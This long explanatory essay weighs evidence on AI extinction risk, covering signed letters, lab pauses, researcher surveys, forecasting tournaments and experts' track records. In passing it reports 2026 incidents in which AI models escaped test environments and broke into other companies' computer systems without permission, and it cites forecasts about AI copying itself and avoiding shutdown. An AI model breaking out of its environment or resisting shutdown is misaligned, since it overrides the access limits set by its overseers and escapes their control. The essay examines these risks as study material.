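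The omissions were probably deliberate. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi praised the wording because people could sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger. Nate Soares criticized it as "softpedaling" for the same reason. He suspected that "emerging risks" was meant to make the public think of break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, while some signatories meant human extinction. The signatures, like those on the 2023 statement, are therefore weak evidence of how likely the signatories think extinction is.

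Signing was also fairly safe. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman as saying that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and both companies endorsed it. In June, each company had called for some way of coordinating a slowdown, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported, so their employees were largely agreeing with management. Some may still have felt exposed, since 267 of the 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to a copy of the list saved on the first day by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*.

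According to a count from the same evening, which thezvi reproduces, 9.8 per cent of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google, including DeepMind. These figures are rough, because the staff totals came from LinkedIn and people had had only a day to sign. But the ranking is what one would expect if worried people had gone to work at Anthropic. The strongest evidence in the letter is the seniority of some signatories, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whose warning that the technology may escape human control at least draws on first-hand knowledge of it.

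### Pauses and dropped promises

Companies can also show that they believe the risk is real by giving something up, and they began to do so in the summer of 2026. Altman described the Hugging Face incident as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their training in August and September. By then, as Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* notes, both had disclosed incidents in which their models escaped from test environments or got into real computer systems without permission.

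A company that pauses loses money and time that its competitors can use, so a pause is better evidence of its beliefs than a signature. The pauses are good evidence that the laboratories took the break-ins seriously, but only weak evidence that anyone there expects AI to kill everyone. A company whose software has just broken into someone else's computers has good reasons to stop and find the fault, including the risk of lawsuits and angry customers, even if its managers think extinction is nonsense. Huang, who does think so, also says that companies should pause when their systems are not safe.

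The same companies have otherwise kept racing, and one has withdrawn a promise to pause. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if its models were about to reach a new level of capability before adequate safeguards were ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. In the new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*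 reports that a board member described the change as a move to more flexible responses.

Building a dangerous machine does not prove that the builder's fear of it is fake, although many people conclude that it does. Someone who thought the machine might ruin the world might still build it if he thought that others would build it anyway. Suppose a chief executive puts the risk of ruin at 25 per cent if every company races, and thinks it would be the same if only his company stopped. If he stopped, he would lose his company and make nobody safer. If he also thinks that a careful company at the front lowers the risk to 24 per cent, he may even regard racing as his duty. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each has a reason to press on whatever the others do.

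That reasoning is also very convenient, because people at any laboratory can tell themselves that theirs is the careful one. Coxon said that a sometimes excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead. Asking for everyone to slow down together doesn't prove much either, because executives risk little by asking while the president of the United States opposes it. Executives might behave in all these ways whether or not they believe in the danger, so the racing is weak evidence about what they believe.

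A laboratory's conduct is much better evidence of whether it will keep its promises than of what its leaders believe about the risk. The 2023 pledge barely constrained Anthropic while its models were far from the threshold, and the company withdrew it as competition intensified. The withdrawal is relevant to whether a laboratory's voluntary commitments can be relied on, but it is weak evidence about Amodei's 25 per cent estimate, since he could have dropped the pledge whether or not he believed the figure.

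### What follows if the speaker is sincere

Coxon and Hinton are very probably sincere, so the hearer can remove most of the discount she applied in case the speaker was a salesman. In the example, this raises the likelihood ratio from 1.33 back to 3. Sincerity cannot raise it further, and the 3 was itself an assumption about how well an honest researcher can tell whether the danger is real.

People have made great sacrifices for false beliefs about the end of the world. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they expected Christ to return that October. Their sacrifice showed that they were sincere, but it was not evidence that they had the right date. AI researchers have far better reasons for their beliefs than Miller's followers had, but an outsider can learn that only by examining those reasons or from a record of how often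 such people turn out to be right.

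## Surveys of AI researchers

Researchers who resign in public, give interviews or sign letters have chosen to speak. If only 2 per cent of 20,000 AI researchers were alarmed, they could still put 400 names to a letter, and the public would hear nothing from the other 19,600. A survey also reaches researchers who have not spoken publicly, so it can test whether those who have are representative of experts in the field.

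A survey of AI researchers cannot test whether any of them are right about the risk of extinction. If training in machine learning does not help people judge that risk, asking 2,000 researchers instead of two gives a more precise measure of what researchers believe, but no better idea of the risk.

### Four rounds of the same survey

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that has surveyed published AI researchers four times. For the first survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), it contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. By 2023 the survey covered five conferences and a journal, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported answers from 2,778 people.

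AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024, but the results did not appear until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

| Year of survey | Replies | Response rate (per cent) | Median risk (per cent) | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by |
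|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21 | 5 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17 | 5 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15 | 5 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2,052 | 10 | 10 | 2042 |

High-level machine intelligence means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The risk in the last three rows is the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2016, AI Impacts asked only about "extremely bad" outcomes and gave extinction as an example.

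Of the researchers who answered the latest survey, in 2024, 51 per cent put the chance of existential catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. People often shorten this to the claim that half of AI researchers see a 10 per cent chance of extinction, but existential catastrophe includes outcomes that people would survive. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says she does not know how much of the probability is for literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share is low, because several respondents wrote comments about other disasters. The median researcher's figure for extinction is therefore probably below 10 per cent, perhaps well below.

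In 2023, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, although 48 per cent of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. In 2024, 34 per cent said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, and another 34 per cent said they would be most optimistic if it developed more slowly.

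### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

The median is the answer in the middle when all the answers are put in order. In 2023 it was 5 per cent, but the mean was 16.2 per cent. Five imaginary researchers who answer 0, 1, 5, 15 and 60 per cent show how this can happen. Their median is 5 and their mean is

(0 + 1 + 5 + 15 + 60) / 5 = 16.2 per cent.

If the most worried of the hypothetical respondents changed her answer from 60 to 20 per cent, the mean would fall to 8.2 per cent and the median would stay at 5 per cent. The real answers were spread just as widely, with the middle 90 per cent of them ranging from 0 to 70 per cent.

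The median is a better guide than the mean to what a typical researcher thinks, and so to whether Hinton's view is typical. The mean depends heavily on people who gave answers such as 60 or 90 per cent, and some of them may have chosen a large number to express alarm.

The median can also mislead, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Researchers became more worried between 2023 and 2024, but the median exaggerates the change. It doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. If just 2 per cent of the 2024 respondents had answered 5 instead of 10, the median would have been below 10.

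### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents slightly different questions to see whether the wording matters. In 2023, some people gave the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment in any way, and their median was 5 per cent. Others gave the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI systems, and their median was 10 per cent.

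The second figure should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could ruin humanity. Chance differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap, but AI Impacts had found the same pattern in 2022. The mention of losing control probably gave people a specific story to imagine, and people think a disaster is more likely when they can picture it.

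The wording had an even larger effect on a question closer to the respondents' expertise. In 2024 they gave a 50% chance of machines outdoing humans at every task by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the answer was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see why automating them all should take 56 years longer. Portfolio reports that the authors do not fully understand the gap either. There was also a gap in 2016, when the two answers were 45 and 122 years away.

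Asking the question differently can produce far lower estimates. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), people first read examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their estimates in the form "1 in X". Their figures for extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts argues that this does not show that researchers who say 5 per cent really mean something tiny, because someone who had a tiny probability in mind and wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1. That is a fair answer, but it does not explain why reading examples about lightning would change a considered opinion about AI. Grace notes that, as far as she knew, the result had been observed only once.

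These effects suggest that many respondents had no settled figure in mind before they were asked, so a layperson cannot simply adopt the figures they gave. The effects do not show that researchers are secretly unworried.

### Who replied, and how much they had thought about it

About nine in ten of the people invited in 2024 did not reply. This would not matter if they had the same opinions as those who did, but worried researchers may be keener to fill in a survey about AI's future. Suppose researchers who put the risk at 10 per cent or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. Then if 51 per cent of the replies came from such people, their true share of the field would be

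0.51 / (0.51 + 2 × 0.49) = 0.34, or 34 per cent.

Even with a bias that strong, a third of the field would be seriously concerned.

AI Impacts has good reasons to think the bias is weaker. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents received $50, which gave people a reason to reply even if the subject didn't interest them. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the end, so few can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Grace also cites an analysis by Hamilton (2003) that puts the expected response rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people at around 10 per cent.

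In the 2023 survey, about 97 per cent of respondents answered at least one question that mentioned extinction. Some critics thought only a handful of people had answered the extinction questions, probably because they misread the design, in which each respondent sees one of three versions of the questions.

The best evidence against bias comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken the survey to warn others about the risk, yet their median estimate in 2023 was also 5 per cent. Only 10.3 per cent of all respondents described the subject as a particular interest.

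But this defence makes the answers weaker evidence. Someone who has given the matter "very little" thought (the questionnaire's example was "I can't remember thinking about this") would probably give much the same figure whether or not the danger was real, so the likelihood ratio for their answer is close to 1. Respondents who had thought a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures, but this supports the survey's estimates only if they had learned something relevant to the question.

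Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports other objections from critics, who object to the framing of the extinction question and think that attention to speculative futures distracts people from present harms such as discrimination. Half of the 2023 respondents, though, answered questions about everyday risks, including misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could give any answer. That is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, because a person can put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and still worry more about something happening now.

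Grace herself sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable". She defends asking for them by pointing out that people used to claim nobody who worked in AI was worried, which would have been a strong reason for the public to relax if true. The survey refutes that claim even if every figure in it is a guess.

Whom a survey invites can matter as much as who replies. In a study by two groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 272 experts judged 18 kinds of AI risk to be more than 10 per cent likely to cause catastrophe by 2030, as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports. These estimates sound far more alarming than the AI Impacts result, but the experts qualified through experience or publications, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in fields such as AI governance and safety, which attract people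 who already think AI dangerous. The panel also counted losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, even if nobody died.

### Whether those who know more are more worried

If most AI researchers have thought little about extinction risk, the views of those who have studied it may be a better guide. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined whether those researchers think differently from their peers. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics and 9 per cent were safety researchers.

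Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. *Instrumental convergence*, for example, is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as keeping themselves running. Only 21 per cent knew the term well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had at most heard of it. (The abstract wrongly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it.) A third had at most heard of the alignment problem.

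The respondents who knew least about these ideas were also the least worried. Of those familiar with *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off" an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

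If learning the arguments makes researchers more concerned about AI, the low estimates of people who have never met those arguments deserve less weight. But the causation could easily run the other way. People who know astrological terms such as "trine" and "sextile" are probably more likely than others to believe in astrology, because believers take the trouble to learn the terms. Similarly, researchers who already fear AI have more reason to read about instrumental convergence than those who think the fear is silly.

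The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, where −1 would be a perfect negative correlation. Differences in familiarity therefore account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief (the square of −0.23).

About ten safety researchers could have produced all of it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship in Cambridge that Field himself attended, so they were certain to know the vocabulary and likely to be worried. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was about 1.6, against 3.3 for everyone else. Suppose all ten knew the term, along with 13 of 100 other respondents, and that among those 100 knowing it made no difference to their opinion. The average among the 23 people who knew the term would be

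(10 × 1.6 + 13 × 3.3) / 23 = 2.6,

compared with 3.3 among those who didn't. That gives a correlation of about −0.25, slightly stronger than the one Field found, even though knowledge has changed nobody's mind.

Field also tested the question more directly in a small experiment, randomly assigning each participant one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that didn't discuss existential risk. If learning the arguments makes people worry, the warnings should have had more effect than the article. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. This is only weak evidence against the view that ignorance explains the scepticism, because only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 for each text, and reading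 an excerpt for a few minutes is a poor substitute for knowing a field.

People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Most participants were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51 per cent agreed that drives towards self-preservation would emerge in advanced AI. The worried participants were also slightly less familiar than the others with standard machine-learning concepts. A layperson cannot conclude from these results that the worried researchers are better informed. Testing this would require following researchers who learned the arguments for a reason unrelated to worry, such as a compulsory course, to see whether their estimates changed.

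### How the famous compare with the field

Hinton's usual figure of 10 to 20 per cent is close to the field's median estimate in 2024, 10 per cent, and its mean, 18.3 per cent. Hinton reached his figure by allowing for what other people think, so the match is not independent confirmation. His own impression, above 50 per cent, is well above the typical answer, as only 26 per cent of respondents gave 25 per cent or more.

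Bengio's 20 per cent is double the median. Amodei's 25 per cent would put him among the most worried quarter of respondents, if things going "really, really badly" means roughly what AI Impacts asked about. LeCun's estimate differs from the median by a much larger factor than either of theirs, but he isn't alone, since at least one in 20 of the 2023 respondents answered zero.

Hubinger's estimate and the one Hinton accepted on *Newsnight* are more alarming than they look beside the survey median of 10 per cent. Both are estimates of the chance that everyone dies within a decade, by 2036. The survey respondents were given no deadline and could count outcomes that people would survive. They also gave an even chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive only after 2042, so many of them would presumably place much of the danger after 2036.

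The best-known people who warn about AI are therefore somewhat more worried than the field as a whole, and much more worried when they speak of extinction within ten years, but their colleagues do not dismiss them as cranks. Someone who knew only Hinton's view should not lower her estimate of the risk much on learning what other researchers said, though someone who had assumed that every researcher agreed with Hubinger should lower hers.

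This comparison uses answers from December 2024, before the incidents that alarmed so many people in 2026. A more recent poll by the news outlet Cybernews, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, covered only 103 researchers. In October 2026, 30.4 per cent of them found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 7.8 per cent found it not at all plausible. Researchers can call a major risk plausible without assigning a particular probability to extinction, but the answers don't suggest that researchers have become less worried.

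Researchers at the leading laboratories, who have the earliest access to new systems, are probably under-represented in the AI Impacts surveys because their employers now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds respondents. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with 12 current and former laboratory employees. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent, and Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented, so the interviews lack the representative sample that a survey is meant to provide.

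### When 241 language models say 10 per cent

Kauk (November 2026) reported the same figure for language models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. He put the general question from the 2023 survey, word for word, to 241 models from 33 developers, asking each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered and averaging the answers. The median was 10.0 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of models gave between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, compared with between 0 and 70 per cent for the middle 90 per cent of researchers who answered the same question in 2023.

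The models' close agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 experts who had studied the danger separately. Developers train these models on overlapping collections of text, which probably include news reports of earlier surveys and of Hinton's estimates, so the models' opinions are not independent, much like those of one leader's many followers.

The models' answers would probably have been 10 per cent whether or not AI is dangerous, as long as people had published the same things about it. The answers therefore give someone who already knows the published figures little reason to change her estimate. The narrow spread supports this explanation, since independent estimates of something so uncertain would be unlikely to agree that closely. Surveys, experts or forecasts came up in 18 per cent of the models' explanations, and Kauk himself thinks the answers are unlikely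 to be independent judgements.

Kauk found two patterns that simple repetition does not obviously explain. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7 per cent for the cheapest to 13 per cent for the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer gave almost the same best estimate but a higher upper limit. Kauk raises the possibility that the estimates of more capable systems reflect information about their own abilities, but says his results do not show this. Expensive models may simply have learned more from the writing of people worried about AI.

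He suggests testing this by withholding published estimates from a model's training data. If a model trained without anyone's p(doom) still answered 10 per cent, it could not be copying a published number, although its answer might reflect worries the researchers expressed elsewhere in their writing. Until someone runs that test, anyone who gets "10 per cent" from a chatbot should assume that the figure repeats the researchers' guesses. If researchers start to consult chatbots before they fill in the next survey, their answers will be less independent too.

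## Forecasting tournaments and track records

A layperson who knows what most AI researchers believe still needs to know how well they predict such things. Nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction, so she can only check how accurate AI researchers and other careful forecasters have been on questions whose answers are now known.

### When a gut feeling deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent years on opposite sides of a dispute about expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who sensed danger in a burning building and got their crews out before the floor gave way, while Kahneman had studied experts who were confident and wrong. In a joint paper in 2009, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough that what the expert notices predicts what happens next, and the expert must have had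 long practice there with prompt, clear feedback. They added that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is sound.

An anaesthetist's work meets both conditions. If she misjudges a dose, the patient's blood pressure shows it within minutes, and the next patient will react in much the same way. A professional stock picker also gets feedback, but prices move too irregularly for him to learn much from it.

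Hinton's work on neural networks met the conditions fairly well, because for decades he changed a network, trained it and saw whether it did better. Human extinction meets neither condition, because it has never happened and nobody has received feedback on a forecast of it. The conditions apply to Hinton's figure because he calls it a gut feeling, and they apply just as much to LeCun's feeling that the danger is negligible. An explicit argument doesn't have to meet them, because other people can check its steps.

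The psychologist Philip Tetlock measured how well experts forecast when conditions are poor. Starting in the 1980s, he asked 284 people who made a living by advising or commenting on politics and economics to put probabilities on tens of thousands of possible outcomes, then compared their forecasts with what happened. A typical question had three possible outcomes: no change, a change in one direction, or a change in the other. On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave each outcome a one-third probability, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Specialists were hardly better in their own subject than well-read outsiders. The experts whom journalists consulted most were, if anything, less accurate than lesser-known ones, perhaps because journalists like confident people with one big idea.

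Tetlock's results weaken the case for choosing experts by fame, although they may apply less to Hinton, who became famous for research rather than punditry. They also give little support to those who dismiss the risk of extinction. Outcomes that his experts had called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15 per cent of the time. He was asking about ordinary political changes, which are common, so LeCun ruling out extinction doesn't mean it has a 15 per cent chance. But the result is a reason to distrust odds of thousands to one when they are based on judgement alone.

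Tetlock later found people who did much better. In tournaments that an American intelligence agency funded from 2011, about 2 per cent of his volunteers, whom he called *superforecasters*, were unusually accurate and stayed so from year to year. Most of the questions they answered were about world events over the next year or so, which gave them the prompt feedback that a forecaster of extinction lacks.

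### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to gather forecasts about human extinction. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar subjects. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments.

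The institute offered money for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Forecasters could not be expected to wait until 2100 for a prize, so for questions beyond 2030 it used *reciprocal scoring*, in which forecasters also predict what the other participants will say and the best predictors win. The idea is that someone who reads the evidence well should be able to predict what other careful readers will conclude.

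The people who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk. This is weak evidence for low estimates, because the superforecasters came out ahead only by being better at predicting one another. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small circle who often discuss forecasts together, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know each other.

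The medians, some of which appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), were as follows.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters (per cent) | Experts (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38 | 3 (AI experts only) |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1 | 6 |
| At least a tenth of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 9 | 20 |

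Extinction here included a fall in the population to below 5,000. The first two rows are easy to confuse. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, confused them in a 2024 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, when he recalled the estimates for AI as 6 and 1 per cent.

The superforecasters' most common reason for a low figure was that killing everyone is very hard. Two million people live in the Sahara, for example, and some tribes have no contact with the outside world. One team argued that an AI system at war with humanity would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate raccoons. This argument is about logistics and motives, so AI researchers have no great advantage in judging it. It is also a much weaker reason to doubt existential catastrophe, because people could lose control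 of their future while many were still alive.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, after months of discussion, neither side had "materially moved the other's views". They find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires. It is less puzzling if the participants were looking for support for what they already thought, knowing that nobody would be able to embarrass them by showing they were wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

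In comments on the institute's announcement, some participants blamed the format, describing slow written threads, teams of mostly anonymous usernames, and single questions that took 90 minutes. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. He also thought that neither group knew much about AI that he didn't, and suspected that most changes of mind were "the blind leading the blind".

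The experts' 3 per cent was not an independent estimate either. The briefing materials listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of them exactly 5 per cent. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Treating the tournament as fresh confirmation of the surveys therefore means partly counting the same opinions twice.

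After the tournament, the institute asked people to suppose that machines able to replace human labour cheaply had arrived by 2070, and to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters who replied gave a median of 1 per cent and the AI experts 6 per cent, up from 0.225 and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI. The rise may come largely from the change of question, because the new one covered extinction from any cause, for which the tournament's medians were already 1 and 6 per cent. It therefore may not show that the superforecasters' earlier estimates were low in large part because they expected slow progress.

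### Why debate did not close the gap

In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people, on AI alone. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), describes how 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all specialists recommended by the project's funder and other effective altruists.

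At the start, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10 per cent. At the end, the figures were 20 and 0.12 per cent. Many of the participants who changed their estimates said the arguments they had heard were not the reason.

Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the disagreement between the sceptics and the worried participants. Lack of effort does not explain it either, since the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant put in 31.

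The institute had hoped that the two sides disagreed about what would happen by 2030, because it would then become clear who was right. It asked them to look for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. Answering one of the best they found would be expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the two sides. An informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests that even people who had studied the matter for weeks were partly relying on one another.

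One crux the participants considered was whether METR, or a similar body, would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1 per cent chance, but said that such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent. That would still be a twentieth of the worried group's estimate. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 makes the 1 per cent chance of such a finding look too low, though it doesn't settle the question, because agents that get into another company's computers may still be easy to switch off.

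The two sides agreed on more than one would expect from their headline figures. Both thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, at 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at 40 per cent. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450.

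The two groups reached these dates from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the extinction of large animals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

A commenter on the institute's summary suggested that the worried side had little choice about this last habit. Anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why the future will be different, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. Another commenter agreed that this was probably the explanation, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. He wrote that when such an argument fails to persuade intelligent people chosen for their accuracy, that is a strong sign that it isn't good enough. He was right that having to rely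 on long arguments doesn't make them reliable. But the sceptics' record supports his conclusion only to a limited extent, because they earned it on questions where assuming slow change usually works.

A layperson who trusts the superforecasters over the experts, or the reverse, is therefore mostly choosing between these starting points. She doesn't need to understand neural networks to think about whether a machine more intelligent than people is more like earlier inventions or more like a new species.

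### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By the middle of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score some of the tournament's answers. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) covers 38 of the 172 questions, on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and clean energy.

Both groups had underestimated AI. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. The experts had given that outcome an 8.6 per cent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across this and three other tests of AI, the experts had given the actual results an average chance of 24.6 per cent and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

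These figures can serve as likelihood ratios. The Olympiad result was 8.6 / 2.3, or 3.7 times, as probable on the experts' view as on the superforecasters'. Someone who had been evenly split on which group to follow about AI progress should now lean towards the experts with a credence of

3.7 / (3.7 + 1) = 0.79, or 79 per cent.

She shouldn't multiply in the other three tests as if they were independent, because faster AI progress overall would have raised all four scores.

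Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters both on these questions and on the AI tests, so their better score on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

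Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the trend, much as in Tetlock's early work. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. This suggests that a layperson would do better to look at many forecasts than to pick a single famous forecaster, at least on questions like these.

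Accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about extinction. This weakens the main reason for preferring the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent to the experts' 3 per cent, which was the superforecasters' better record. It also weakens Huang's complaint that people who predict doom have a horrible record, since in this group they were about as accurate as the other participants.

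The next batch of questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists (roughly, AI as capable as people at most kinds of thinking). The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent. The institute can then test whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about extinction from those who don't.

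### From capabilities to extinction

A forecast of extinction combines several judgements, and a record on AI capabilities tests only some of them. Suppose a worried forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance that AI more capable than people arrives this century, a 50 per cent chance that people then lose control of it, and a 40 per cent chance that everyone dies if they do. Her figure for extinction by this route is

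0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18, or 18 per cent.

A sceptic gives 30, 5 and 10 per cent for the same three steps, which makes

0.3 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0015, or 0.15 per cent.

When the AI arrives, the worried forecaster has been right about capabilities and the sceptic wrong, and both replace their first number, the probability that it arrives, with 1. Her estimate of the risk rises to 20 per cent and his to 0.5 per cent. Her estimate was 120 times his and is now 40 times his, so most of their disagreement remains.

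The worried forecaster's victory might still be some evidence about the other two steps. If she predicted the AI because she understood how such systems develop, she may also understand why they would be hard to control. But her success is no evidence about control if she simply expects every technology to advance quickly. The near-zero correlation in the tournament suggests that such success is weak evidence about the other steps, though the correlation comes from only 38 questions, many of which were not about AI.

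Waiting won't settle the matter either, unless extinction occurs. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the chance of extinction by 2036 is 10 per cent or zero. If humanity survives to 2036, her credence in the 10 per cent estimate should fall only from 50 per cent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 1), or 47 per cent. A person who had given that estimate would deserve almost as much trust as before.

### The records of individuals

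Few prominent AI researchers have entered forecasting tournaments, so people judge them by remarks that the researchers or their critics remember. The pioneers' best-known success was their early bet on neural networks, but they gave no date or probability that anyone could score.

Huang prefers to cite Hinton's failed prediction about radiologists. In 2016 Hinton told an audience in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now", because it was obvious that neural networks would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later hospitals still employ radiologists, and many would like to hire more. AI has become good at finding particular signs of disease in scans, but radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and they take responsibility for the diagnosis. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only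 image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

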